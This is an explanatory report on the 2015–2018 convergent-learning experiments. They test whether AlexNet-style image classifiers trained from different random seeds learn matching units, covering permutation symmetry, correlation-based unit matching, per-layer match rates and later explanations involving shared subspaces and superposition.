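# Do Image Classifiers Trained from Different Seeds Learn the Same Units? The Convergent-Learning Experiments of 2015–2018

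## What does it mean for two networks to learn the same units?

Convergent learning is the tendency of independently trained neural networks to learn similar internal features. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used the term for two kinds of similarity. Either individual features in one network resemble individual features in another, or small groups of features in each network span similar low-dimensional spaces. Between 2015 and 2018, they and several other groups trained the same image classifier more than once from different random starting weights, then compared the features each run had learned.

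### A convolutional image classifier

AlexNet is the running example because Li and colleagues used a close variant of it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the original to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1000 classes (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). It has about 60 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An image enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), then three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8). Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and fc8 produces one score per class.

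A convolutional layer processes its input one small window at a time. In conv1 the window covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 numbers, and a kernel is a matching set of 363 weights. The layer multiplies each number in the window by its weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a rectified linear function, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The window then moves four pixels along, and the layer applies the same kernel again. Over the whole image this produces a 55 × 55 grid of results, called the kernel's feature map. Conv1 has 96 kernels, so it produces 96 maps, or 290,400 numbers for every image. Without a nonlinearity such as ReLU between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels.

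In this report, a unit is either one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one kernel together with its feature map, or one neuron of a fully connected layer, which takes input from everything in the previous layer. Researchers also call units "neurons", "filters" or "feature maps". A unit's activation is the number it outputs. A conv1 unit has 3,025 activations per image, one for each position, while a unit in a fully connected layer has only one.

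The kernel sizes below come from the chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, and the unit counts and map sizes come from Li and colleagues.

| Layer | Units | Activations per unit and image | Kernel window |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 11 × 11 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 5 × 5 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 3 × 3 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 3 × 3 |
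| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 3 × 3 |
| fc6, fc7 | 4096 each | 1 | none |
| fc8 | 1000 | 1 | none |

From conv2 onwards, kernels take the previous layer's feature maps as input instead of pixels, so their units respond to combinations of the patterns detected in that layer. The network learns these patterns through training, which starts with random weights and adjusts all of them, one small batch of images at a time, to reduce the classification error. Units in later layers are harder to describe than those in conv1, where Li and colleagues note that networks trained on natural images tend to learn detectors for oriented edges and blobs of colour.

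The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Most importantly, it fixes the starting weights, which in AlexNet are small values drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. It usually also fixes the order of the training images. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same architecture, data and training procedure.

### Why unit 7 has no fixed counterpart

Take a network with two inputs, the brightness *L* of a left pixel and *R* of a right pixel, and two hidden units between input and output. One unit is active when the left pixel is brighter, the other when the right one is:

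$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(L - R), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(R - L), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2 .$$

For *L* = 5 and *R* = 2, the first unit outputs 3, the second outputs 0, and the result *y* is 6. If we swap the units and keep each one's outgoing weight with it, the first unit now computes ReLU(*R* − *L*) and has outgoing weight −1, while the second computes ReLU(*L* − *R*) and has outgoing weight 2. The new network still gives 6 for these pixels and matches the original for every other pair, so the two networks compute the same function with different lists of weights.

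This is permutation symmetry. For a layer of any width, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out, the output is a sum over hidden units,

$$\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of unit *j*, $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity and $a_j$ holds the outgoing weights. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The channels of a convolutional network can trade places in the same way, a point that *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) makes explicitly, provided the kernels of the next layer reorder their inputs to match.

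The 96 units of AlexNet's conv1 alone have about 10^150 equivalent orderings. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the count for ResNet-50, a later and deeper image classifier, at 10^55109. They credit Hecht-Nielsen with describing the symmetry in 1990, and point out that only the seed decides which of the equivalent orderings a run ends in. The starting weights of all the units in a layer come from the same distribution, so no position in the layer is more likely than another to become, say, the detector for vertical edges. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 7 in one run to correspond to unit 7 in another. Its counterpart, if it has one, could be anywhere in the layer, so researchers have to search for it.

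The order of the units can differ between runs only in the hidden layers. The input pixels arrive in a fixed order, and the class labels tie each unit of fc8, the output layer, to one class, so unit 7 of fc8 represents the same class in every run.

Averaging the two-pixel network with its swapped copy, weight by weight, makes every incoming weight zero, so two perfect networks combine into one that outputs nothing for any image. For the same reason, engineers who train copies of a network on many machines in parallel cannot simply average the copies from time to time. Undoing the shuffle first, by finding the corresponding units, might help, and Li and colleagues gave this as one reason for their study.

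ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, although the unit's activations become ten times as large. A sensible comparison between units has to disregard scale as well as order, so Li and colleagues compared units by the correlation of their activations.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

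Li and colleagues trained four networks, each from a different seed. The class each network scored highest was correct for 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the validation images, which were not used in training. This spread of a fifth of a percentage point is only weak evidence that the four runs found the same solution. Two networks with these accuracies could in principle both be right on as few as 17% of the images, and even two networks that agreed on every image could reach their answers through different intermediate steps. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) describe the alternative that the networks might describe the same object from different views.

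Suppose one run contains two units whose activations on any given image are *u*₁ and *u*₂. The units in another run could relate to them in several ways.

The second network might contain the same two units at different positions, perhaps as units 31 and 80 of the same layer. Reordering the layer's units would then make the two networks match.

The second run might instead contain two units with activations *v*₁ = *u*₁ + *u*₂ and *v*₂ = *u*₁ + 3*u*₂. Neither copies a unit in the first run, but the original activations can be recovered from them, since *u*₁ = (3*v*₁ − *v*₂)/2 and *u*₂ = (*v*₂ − *v*₁)/2. The two pairs span the same subspace but use different axes for it. A group of units' subspace is the set of all activation patterns obtainable as weighted sums of those units. Wang and colleagues count this as agreement because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so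 any sum available from one pair is available from the other. For example, a unit that computes 4*u*₁ + *u*₂ in the first run can compute 5.5*v*₁ − 1.5*v*₂ in the second and get the same number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, state the general rule: if an invertible matrix mixes a layer's activations and its inverse is applied to the next layer's weights, the output does not change. This rule covers only what the next layer can compute from the activations. The layer itself cannot produce every such mixture of its own activations, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, and training may well favor some axes over others.

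The remaining possibility is that no weighted sum of the second network's units recovers *u*₁ or *u*₂. In that case, the second network represents something else but classifies about as well.

A real layer may mix these cases. Some units may have close copies, others may have counterparts only as a group, and others may have none, in proportions that change from layer to layer. Real matches are also inexact, so every study has to decide how close a match must be to count. The definition of convergent learning covers both copied units and shared subspaces, so saying that two networks converge can describe two rather different findings.

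### Local and distributed codes

The difference between copied units and shared subspaces bears on an older dispute about local and distributed representations. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a local representation as one in which each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

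Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates the range between local and distributed codes with coloured shapes, an example he takes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four shapes and four colours, a purely local code needs sixteen units, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". A code with one unit per shape and one per colour needs eight. Four units are enough if every coloured shape gets its own on-off pattern, but then no single unit stands for anything one could name. The eight-unit code is local for "red" but distributed for "red circle", so the labels depend on which items one is counting. In the studies of trained networks, the items are features, so a code is local if single units carry separate features and distributed if a pattern over many units carries a feature.

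Li and colleagues compared runs for evidence of which kind of code a network has. If every unit in a layer had a close copy in the other network, they would suspect a local code throughout, because something must make those particular axes important enough to recur in a second run. If predicting one unit took a weighted sum over nearly the whole of the other layer, they would call the code fully distributed, meaning that individual units are interchangeable axes of one large space. They call the intermediate case, where a handful of units in one network predicts a unit in the other, a slightly distributed code. Failure to predict a unit at all is little evidence for any of these, since two networks could each have a perfectly local code for different features.

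Inferring a local code from matching units is reasonable but not conclusive, because a unit could have an excellent match in every network and still represent two features. Earlier visualisations had found units that respond to both wheels and faces. Li and colleagues list as an open question whether such units recur consistently or are accidents of one run.

### Why the next run matters for interpretability

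Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, and with image classifiers they have often started from single units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be convenient if each neuron of an ImageNet classifier fired only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Bau (2024) writes in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that some neurons do seem to encode specific concepts, but many others have no clear mapping to one.

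A researcher who establishes that unit 31 of conv3 detects a certain texture has learned a fact about one training run. Whether it is also a fact about the architecture and the data depends on what another seed would have produced. If the same units recur in a different order, the description still holds once someone has matched them up. If only subspaces recur, a description of the group may still hold while the description of unit 31 does not. If neither recurs, researchers have to repeat the work after every retraining. The hope that findings carry over, even between different models, later became the claim of universality, and *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports a growing though not unanimous view that good networks learn similar representations.

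A small, overlapping group of researchers ran these experiments. Li and colleagues presented a preliminary version of their study at a workshop in December 2015 and the full paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2016. Yosinski, one of the study's two lead authors, then worked with Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues on *SVCCA* (2017), which compared whole layers as subspaces. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio refined that method and applied it to groups of networks in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018). Hopcroft, the senior author of Li and colleagues' study, returned to its question with Wang and colleagues in 2018, this time with a formal theory of when two groups of units match.

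## How were units in different networks paired?

### Four networks without the two-GPU split

Li and colleagues trained their four networks, Net1 to Net4, on the photographs from the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. The networks came close to the original AlexNet's accuracy of 59.3%, although Li and colleagues had changed AlexNet's architecture in two places.

The more important change removed a division that came from AlexNet's hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained on graphics processors (GPUs) with 3 GB of memory each, too little for the network they wanted, so they divided its units evenly between two GPUs that exchanged data only at certain layers. Units in conv2, conv4 and conv5 took input only from the half of the previous layer on their own GPU, while conv3 units took input from all of conv2. Because of this wiring, the conv1 kernels on one GPU became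 largely indifferent to colour, while those on the other became largely colour-specific. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw this difference in every run, whatever the starting weights.

Two networks with this wiring would resemble each other partly because their designers had divided them in the same way. Li and colleagues wanted to study only the grouping that arises during training, so they connected every unit to all channels of the preceding layer.

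The other change concerns local response normalisation, which divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of nearby channels at the same position. Li and colleagues applied it after the pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps, because that was the default in Caffe, their training software. Channels are nearby if they are close in the layer's numbering, even though that numbering is arbitrary. Reordering the units of conv1 or conv2 in AlexNet therefore does not leave the network's function exactly unchanged, whereas it would in a plain ReLU network.

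### Correlating the activations

Li and colleagues ran each trained network on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and computed statistics of every unit's activations. A unit in a fully connected layer has one activation per image, or 50,000 in total. A convolutional unit has one for each position in its feature map, which gives about 151 million for a conv1 unit, and its statistics were averaged over both images and positions.

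Write $X_{l,i}^{(n)}$ for the activation of unit *i* in layer *l* of network *n*, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all these samples. Each unit has a mean and a standard deviation,

$$\mu_{l,i}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}\big[X_{l,i}^{(n)}\big], \qquad \sigma_{l,i}^{(n)} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_{l,i}^{(n)} - \mu_{l,i}^{(n)})^2\big]} .$$

Subtracting the mean from an activation and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standardised activation,

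$$z_{l,i}^{(n)} = \frac{X_{l,i}^{(n)} - \mu_{l,i}^{(n)}}{\sigma_{l,i}^{(n)}} .$$

The within-net correlation of units *i* and *j* in the same network is the average product of their standardised activations. The between-net correlation has the same form, but takes unit *j* from another network *m*:

$$c_{l,i,j}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_{l,i}^{(n)}\,z_{l,j}^{(n)}\big], \qquad c_{l,i,j}^{(n,m)} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_{l,i}^{(n)}\,z_{l,j}^{(m)}\big] .$$

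These are ordinary Pearson correlations, which lie between −1 and 1. They are high when the two units tend to rise above their own averages on the same images and at the same positions. Squaring a correlation gives the share of one unit's variance that a straight-line prediction from the other unit explains. A correlation of 0.95 therefore corresponds to about 90% of the variance, 0.5 to 25%, and 0.3 to 9%.

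Li and colleagues compared units only with units in the same layer. For conv1, each pair of networks gives a 96 × 96 table of between-net correlations, with a row for every unit of one network and a column for every unit of the other. The diagonal of this table has no special meaning until the corresponding units have been identified, whereas the diagonal of a within-net table is all ones because each unit correlates perfectly with itself.

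Correlation ignores scale, so a unit that outputs 0, 1, 2 and 5 on four images has a correlation of exactly 1 with a unit that outputs 0, 10, 20 and 50. Similar units in different networks can differ in scale. In Net1, the conv2 unit that responds to horizontal lines has an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 average 27.2 and 26.9. These units would seem very different if they were compared by the distance between their activations.

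Later work supports pairing units by correlation, at least for one purpose. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, reordered the units of one trained network to match another, then searched for a path of intermediate networks between the two along which accuracy stays high. With a small architecture, pairing units by correlation gave better paths than pairing them by the smallest squared distance. Activations taken after the ReLU, where Li and colleagues measured them, also worked better than those taken before it. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Tatro and colleagues got the same pairing from 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 images, so ImageNet's 50,000 validation images were probably more than enough.

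The correlation between two units depends partly on the position of the feature they detect. Suppose two conv1 kernels both detect a vertical edge, but one has the edge at the centre of its 11-pixel window and the other has it three pixels to the right. A person would describe both kernels in the same words, but they respond most strongly to edges in slightly different places, so their correlation is lower than it would be if the positions matched.

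### Choosing partners from the table

Li and colleagues chose partners in two ways. In semi-matching, each unit of Net1 gets the Net2 unit with which it correlates most, even if another Net1 unit already has the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every unit a different partner and makes the sum of the correlations as large as possible. If $P(i)$ is the Net2 partner of Net1's unit *i*, the aim is to find the reordering $P$ that maximises

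$$\sum_i c_{l,i,P(i)}^{(1,2)} .$$

An invented example shows how the results can differ. One network has units A, B and C, and the other has units a, b and c.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Semi-matching takes the highest value in each row. It pairs A with a (0.95) and both B and C with b (0.80 and 0.85), which leaves c without a partner. The average is 0.87.

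One-to-one matching has six possible pairings. The best is A–a, B–b and C–c, with a total of 2.05 and an average of 0.68. It pairs C with c at only 0.30, although C matches b closely, even more closely than B does. Swapping the partners of B and C would lower the total, because B's match would drop to 0.15, losing more than C's would gain.

One shortcut is to take the highest value in the table, cross out its row and column, and repeat. This gives A–a (0.95), then C–b (0.85), and finally B–c (0.15), for a total of 1.95. Choosing C–b leaves B with a poor match. This shortcut is often called "greedy matching", but in the notebook that Li and colleagues released with their code, that term means semi-matching.

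A poor one-to-one partner is thus weak evidence that a unit's feature is missing from the other network. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may have different numbers of units for the same feature. If Net1 has six units for human faces and Net2 has five, one of the six must be paired with an almost unrelated unit.

Semi-matching has the opposite weakness, since it can give a high average while leaving units of the second network unmatched. It also depends on the direction of the comparison. If the example is matched from the columns instead, the best match is A for a (0.95), C for b (0.85) and C again for c (0.30), and the average drops from 0.87 to 0.70. Li and colleagues show semi-matching only from Net1's side. A wider second layer also tends to raise the average, because each unit has more candidates. The semi-matching total can never be lower than the one-to-one total, because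 semi-matching maximises the same sum but allows units to share a match.

After finding a one-to-one matching, Li and colleagues reordered Net2's units so that each had the same index as its partner in Net1. This puts the matched correlations along the diagonal of the between-net table. The reordering undoes the shuffle as far as possible, and they hoped it might make averaging two networks feasible.

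In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) later tried such averaging on newer networks, using the same matching method. Their matched units typically had a correlation of only about 0.4. When two units have equal variance and correlation *r*, the average of their activations has (1 + *r*)/2 times that variance, or 70% for *r* = 0.4. This loss of variance builds up from layer to layer, until the last layers of a deep averaged network give nearly the same output for every image. Rescaling the averaged units to restore their variance removed about three quarters of the resulting loss in performance for a pair of ResNet-50 networks.

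### Finding the best one-to-one matching

Trying every pairing works for three units but is infeasible for the 96 units of conv1. Li and colleagues write that the best matching can be found efficiently with the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which Hopcroft, their senior author, published with Richard Karp in 1973. In its standard form, however, that algorithm forms as many pairs as possible from a list of allowed pairs, regardless of how good each pair is. If any unit in one network may pair with any unit in the other, as in a table of correlations, the algorithm could return any of the six complete pairings in the example.

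Choosing the complete pairing with the best total is called the assignment problem, and the usual method is the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. Tatro and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues both describe the 2015 matching in these terms. Tatro and colleagues score each pair as 1 minus its correlation and minimize the total, which is the same as maximizing the total correlation. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses an assignment step of this kind.

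In the three-unit example, the costs are 0.05, 0.80 and 0.90 for A; 0.70, 0.20 and 0.85 for B; and 0.90, 0.15 and 0.70 for C. The Hungarian algorithm first subtracts the smallest cost in each row from the whole row, and then does the same for each column:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Every complete pairing uses each row and each column once, so these subtractions lower every pairing's total by the same amount and cannot change which one is best. No remaining entry is negative, so a complete pairing made up entirely of zeros must be optimal. Here A–a, B–b and C–c form such a pairing. When none exists, the algorithm adjusts the table further to create new zeros and tries again. The number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of units.

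Li and colleagues' notebook doesn't show whether they solved the weighted problem, because it calls a helper function, max_match_order, without showing the algorithm inside it. In conv1, the function's pairs have an average correlation of 0.66. Semi-matching reaches 0.70, which no one-to-one matching can exceed. A method that ignored the correlations would have been very unlikely to come so close.

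The logged running times also fit a method for the weighted problem. The function took about 11 seconds for the 96 units of conv1, 208 seconds for the 256 units of conv2, and 689 and 702 seconds for the 384 units of conv3 and conv4. If running time grew with the cube of the number of units, 256 units would take roughly 210 seconds and 384 units roughly 710. At the slower growth rate of Hopcroft–Karp, 384 units would take only about six minutes. The citation of Hopcroft–Karp was therefore probably imprecise, and the matchings are probably sound. Any exact method for the assignment problem reaches the same best total, so the choice among them affects only the running time.

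Li and colleagues report pairings for the five convolutional layers but not for fc6 and fc7. Running time may be one reason, since pairing the 4096 units of fc6 would have taken about ten days if the time kept growing with the cube of the number of units.

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) uses both strict one-to-one matching and soft matching, in which a unit can be matched partly to each of several units in the other network.

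### Would a different measure of similarity change the pairs?

Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so it can miss other kinds of dependence between two units. For example, in the two-pixel network, whenever one of the hidden units ReLU(*L* − *R*) and ReLU(*R* − *L*) is active, the other is zero. If *L* − *R* follows a bell curve centred on zero, their correlation is about −0.47. A search for the highest correlation would not pair them, even though each unit's activation gives information about the other's.

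Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_a \sum_b p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the probability that *X* has the value *a* while *Y* has the value *b*, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the probabilities of each value on its own. If the units are independent, $p(a,b)$ equals $p(a)\,p(b)$, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. For the two-pixel units, the mutual information is one bit, which is the information in knowing which pixel is brighter.

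Activations vary continuously, so Li and colleagues had to sort them into bins to estimate these probabilities. For each pair of units, they drew 60,000 random activation samples and divided each unit's range into bins holding 5% of its activations. They added a separate bin for activations up to 0.000001, because a ReLU outputs zero for a large share of its inputs. Without it, a unit that output zero on 60% of the samples would have twelve of its twenty bins at zero. The 5% bins depend only on the order of a unit's activations, so they also make the estimate insensitive to scale.

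The results were similar to those for correlation. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 stayed the same. Li and colleagues also took several strongly and weakly correlated pairs from conv1 and conv2 and plotted one unit's activations against the other's, using 5,000 images. They judged the patterns simple enough for correlation to be an adequate measure.

This check covers only conv1 and conv2 in one pair of networks, Net1 and Net2, so it is narrower than Li and colleagues' general conclusion that mutual information would not change the findings. Their code takes the highest value in each row, which is semi-matching, although they describe it as a one-to-one alignment. The eight best pairs are also the easiest test, because units that are almost copies should score highly on any reasonable measure. A different measure would be more likely to matter for units with middling correlations,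 and in conv3 to conv5, where correlation finds fewer close matches.

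## Which layers matched one to one?

Close matches between Net1 and Net2 were common in conv1 and rare in conv4. Li and colleagues measured the share of Net1 units that had no match in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5. The table gives this share and the share that did have such a match. It also gives, from their notebook, the average correlation under each pairing method and the share of units that both methods paired with the same partner.

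| Layer | Units | No partner above 0.5 | Partner above 0.5 | Average, semi-matching | Average, one-to-one | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 83% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 73% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 63% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 58% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 37% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 62% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 8% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 58% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 25% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 64% |

About 80 of the 96 units in conv1 had a partner, compared with about 30 of the 384 in conv4. The phrase "no match in Net2" suggests that Li and colleagues looked at each unit's best partner, as semi-matching does. If so, one-to-one matching would leave at least as many units without a partner.

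Matched units can still differ considerably, since a correlation of 0.5 means only 25% shared variance. Two units correlated at 0.70, the semi-matching average for conv1, share about half their variance, and two correlated at 0.37, the average for conv4, share about 14%. So although 83% of conv1 units have a recognisably similar unit in the other network, fewer have a near-copy.

Layer width does not explain the decline with depth. Wider layers should have higher best correlations, but conv1 is the narrowest layer and has the best matches. The percentages also differ between layers of equal width, with 63% for conv2 and 25% for conv5, and 37% for conv3 and 8% for conv4.

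Li and colleagues describe this pattern inconsistently. They first write that conv1 and conv5 have the highest matches, with worse ones in between, and then that conv1 and conv2 are more convergent than conv3, conv4 and conv5. The threshold counts and the averages both support the second claim. Conv5 ranks fourth of the five layers, ahead of only conv4. They suggest that the poor matching in the middle layers may be related to earlier work by Yosinski and others, who found signs of greater complexity in the intermediate layers when they studied how hard networks are to optimise.

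All these figures come from one of the six possible pairs of networks, compared in one direction. The drop from 83% to 8% is probably too large to be a peculiarity of that pair, but the recovery in conv5 is less certain. Kapoor and colleagues criticise the wider literature for relying on a handful of models and a single measure, and have since compared layers across dozens of vision models.

The published matches also stop at conv5, although Li and colleagues gathered activation statistics for fc6 and fc7, and their notebook loads the between-net correlations for those layers. Running time cannot explain why they left out semi-matching there, because it needs only the highest value in each row of the correlation table. Their results therefore don't show whether matching continues to improve towards fc8, where the class labels fix which units correspond.

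### The best and worst pairs

Li and colleagues sorted the conv1 units by semi-matching correlation, which fell from near 1 to about 0.3. They then displayed the image patches that most strongly activated each unit in the eight best and eight worst pairs of each layer. In conv1 to conv3, the best pairs looked like nearly perfect counterparts. The worst-matched Net1 units seemed to detect features that Net2 lacked, or at least that no single Net2 unit had learned.

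These pictures show the extremes. Eight units are only 2% of conv3, and the strongest patches show what activates a unit most, whereas the correlation uses every activation. Some low correlations in conv1 may also be due only to differences in an edge's position.

The two pairing methods mostly agree at the top of the curve, where a unit's best partner is usually free. Li and colleagues write that further down, the one-to-one partner is often much worse. The notebook's averages suggest a smaller difference. In conv1, the 26 units that received different partners from the two methods account for the whole gap of 0.04 between the averages, so their correlations fell by about 0.15 on average. In conv4 the corresponding drop is only about 0.06. Forbidding shared partners greatly lowers the correlation for some units, but most of the fall in correlation from conv1 to conv4 occurs even when sharing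 is allowed.

### Why some units have no partner

When even a unit's best correlation is low, Li and colleagues infer that its feature is rare, learned in some training runs but not others. When only the one-to-one correlation is low, they suggest that the networks use different numbers of units for the same subspace, as in their example of six face units in Net1 and five in Net2.

If the units in the face example are near-copies of each other, semi-matching pairs all six well and only one-to-one matching leaves one unmatched. Extra copies therefore cannot explain the low correlations in conv4, which occur under both methods. But units can also cover the same subspace without being copies. If a Net1 unit is the sum of five uncorrelated Net2 units with equal variance, its correlation with each is 1/√5, or about 0.45. It then has no partner above the threshold, although the five together predict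 it perfectly.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, propose another possibility based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using each unit for several of them. Two networks might then have the same features but mix them differently. If a unit in one network carries a single feature and its best partner in the other mixes *n* uncorrelated features equally, including that one, their correlation is 1/√*n*, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four. If one network groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while the other groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the best partners share one of their two features and correlate at only 0.5.

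These explanations lead to different predictions for an unmatched Net1 unit:

| Explanation | Best single partner in Net2 | Weighted sum of Net2 units | Other training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net2 lacks the feature | Weak | Predicts poorly | Only some contain a good partner |
| Net1 has more copies | Strong, but already taken | Predicts well | Most contain a good partner |
| Same subspace, different axes | Weak or middling | Predicts well | Few contain a good partner |
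| Same features, mixed differently | Weak or middling | May predict only partly | Few contain a good partner |

The last column is the most direct test of whether a feature is rare. A feature missing from Net2 could still be common if Net3 and Net4 both learned it, but Li and colleagues report matches only for Net1 and Net2. Two networks are enough to identify an unmatched unit but not to estimate how often training produces it. Li and colleagues went on to fit weighted sums, and Wang and colleagues later devised a formal test for shared subspaces.

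Some direct evidence suggests that the two networks can have different numbers of units for the same feature. When Li and colleagues grouped the units of both networks by their correlations, one group had four Net1 units and three Net2 units that all seemed to respond to green objects. Another group, for red and magenta objects, had three units from each network. Some groups contained units from only one network, which would be expected if the other network lacked those features but could also happen if the two networks mixed features differently.

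Soft matching allows partial matches, but it does not solve the problem of unequal numbers here. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) presents it as a symmetric alternative to semi-matching. Every unit in a network must still have the same total weight, so six face units in one network cannot all be fully matched to five in another. Longon and colleagues note that soft matching reduces to the best one-to-one matching when both layers have the same number of units, as they do in Li and colleagues' networks.

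In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that if two networks' activations are linearly related in two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every unit's nonlinearity, the units of the earlier layer must match individually, up to a change of scale. Their theorem counts duplicate units once, so it also allows one network to have six copies of a unit where the other has five. The low match rate in conv4 suggests that Li and colleagues' networks were far from meeting these conditions.

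*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that unmatched units can still share a subspace. Thobani and colleagues trained AlexNet-type networks from different seeds and predicted each network's activations from weighted sums of another's. The predictions were accurate at every layer before the nonlinearity but only moderately accurate after it, especially in the intermediate layers. Matching individual units gave the worst predictions of all the methods they compared. Li and colleagues measured activations after the ReLU, so their low correlations in the middle layers may overstate how much the networks differ. The comparison is imperfect because Thobani and colleagues trained without class labels, on 64 × 64 images, and used a smooth, noisy nonlinearity instead of ReLU.

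Longon and colleagues first tested their explanation on small networks that had to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Two networks trained from different seeds arranged their shared features differently, and almost every unit's best match in the other network had a similarity below 0.5. With 32 units, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, so the poor matches were not due to missing features. Longon and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, which convert a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, with each number meant to track one feature. Matching these numbers instead of the units sharply raised the similarity for networks with 16 and 32 units, but lowered it for those with 8, which had few features in common.

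For pairs of ResNet-50 image classifiers, the same procedure raised similarity in a late layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. Different mixing may therefore explain some unmatched units in deep layers, but the evidence for this is weaker in middle layers. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders might create similarities as well as uncover existing ones.

Rarity and mixing may be connected. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, model a network that has more features than units and must decide which to separate cleanly. They rank features by importance, a quantity that reflects how common and how useful each one is, and let it fall as $r^{-\beta}$ with rank *r*, where β is greater than 1. Each feature gets an isolation score $s_r$, which is high when one unit carries almost nothing else. Making a feature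 cleaner brings diminishing returns, and the total isolation available is limited by the number of units. The best allocation is

$$s_r = \max\left(\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1,\; 0\right),$$

where $r_0$ is a cutoff that rises with the number of units. With β = 2 and $r_0$ = 10, the most important feature scores 99, the fifth scores 3, and the tenth and all later ones score 0. In this model, the features at the top get units that recur in other networks, while those beyond the cutoff remain in mixtures that differ from run to run. A unit without a partner might then contain several less important features that the other network also has.

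Dravid and colleagues tested their account on much larger transformer networks. They used GPT-5.4, a language model that can interpret images, to classify each unit by whether it responded to a single coherent visual feature. As the networks grew, the share of units that did so rose among units that recurred in another network and fell among the rest. This result fits their account but is only indirect evidence about AlexNet, because the networks they compared had different architectures and training objectives.

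### How active are matching units?

Correlation doesn't measure the size of activations, so Li and colleagues compared sizes separately. For each layer of all four networks, including fc6 and fc7, they calculated every unit's average activation and sorted the averages from highest to lowest. The sorted curves were similar across networks. Depending on the layer, the most active units had average activations ten to a hundred times those of the least active.

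Li and colleagues describe the four networks' distributions of average activation as almost identical, which holds for most of each curve but not for the most active units. The highest average ranged from 98 to 130 in conv1 and from about 49 to 120 in conv2.

Networks with similar curves can also have different features at the same ranks. In conv1, the two most active units in Net1 responded to constant patches of black or light blue, but none of the eight most active units in Net2 or Net3 did. The most active edge detector was horizontal in Net1 and Net4 but vertical in Net2 and Net3. In conv2, Net1's unit for horizontal lines was about four and a half times as active as its counterparts in Net2 and Net4, and had no equivalent among the eight most active units in Net3.

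Across the networks, conv1 units that detect broad, slowly varying patterns were generally more active than those that detect fine detail. Li and colleagues attribute this to natural images having, on average, more energy at low spatial frequencies.

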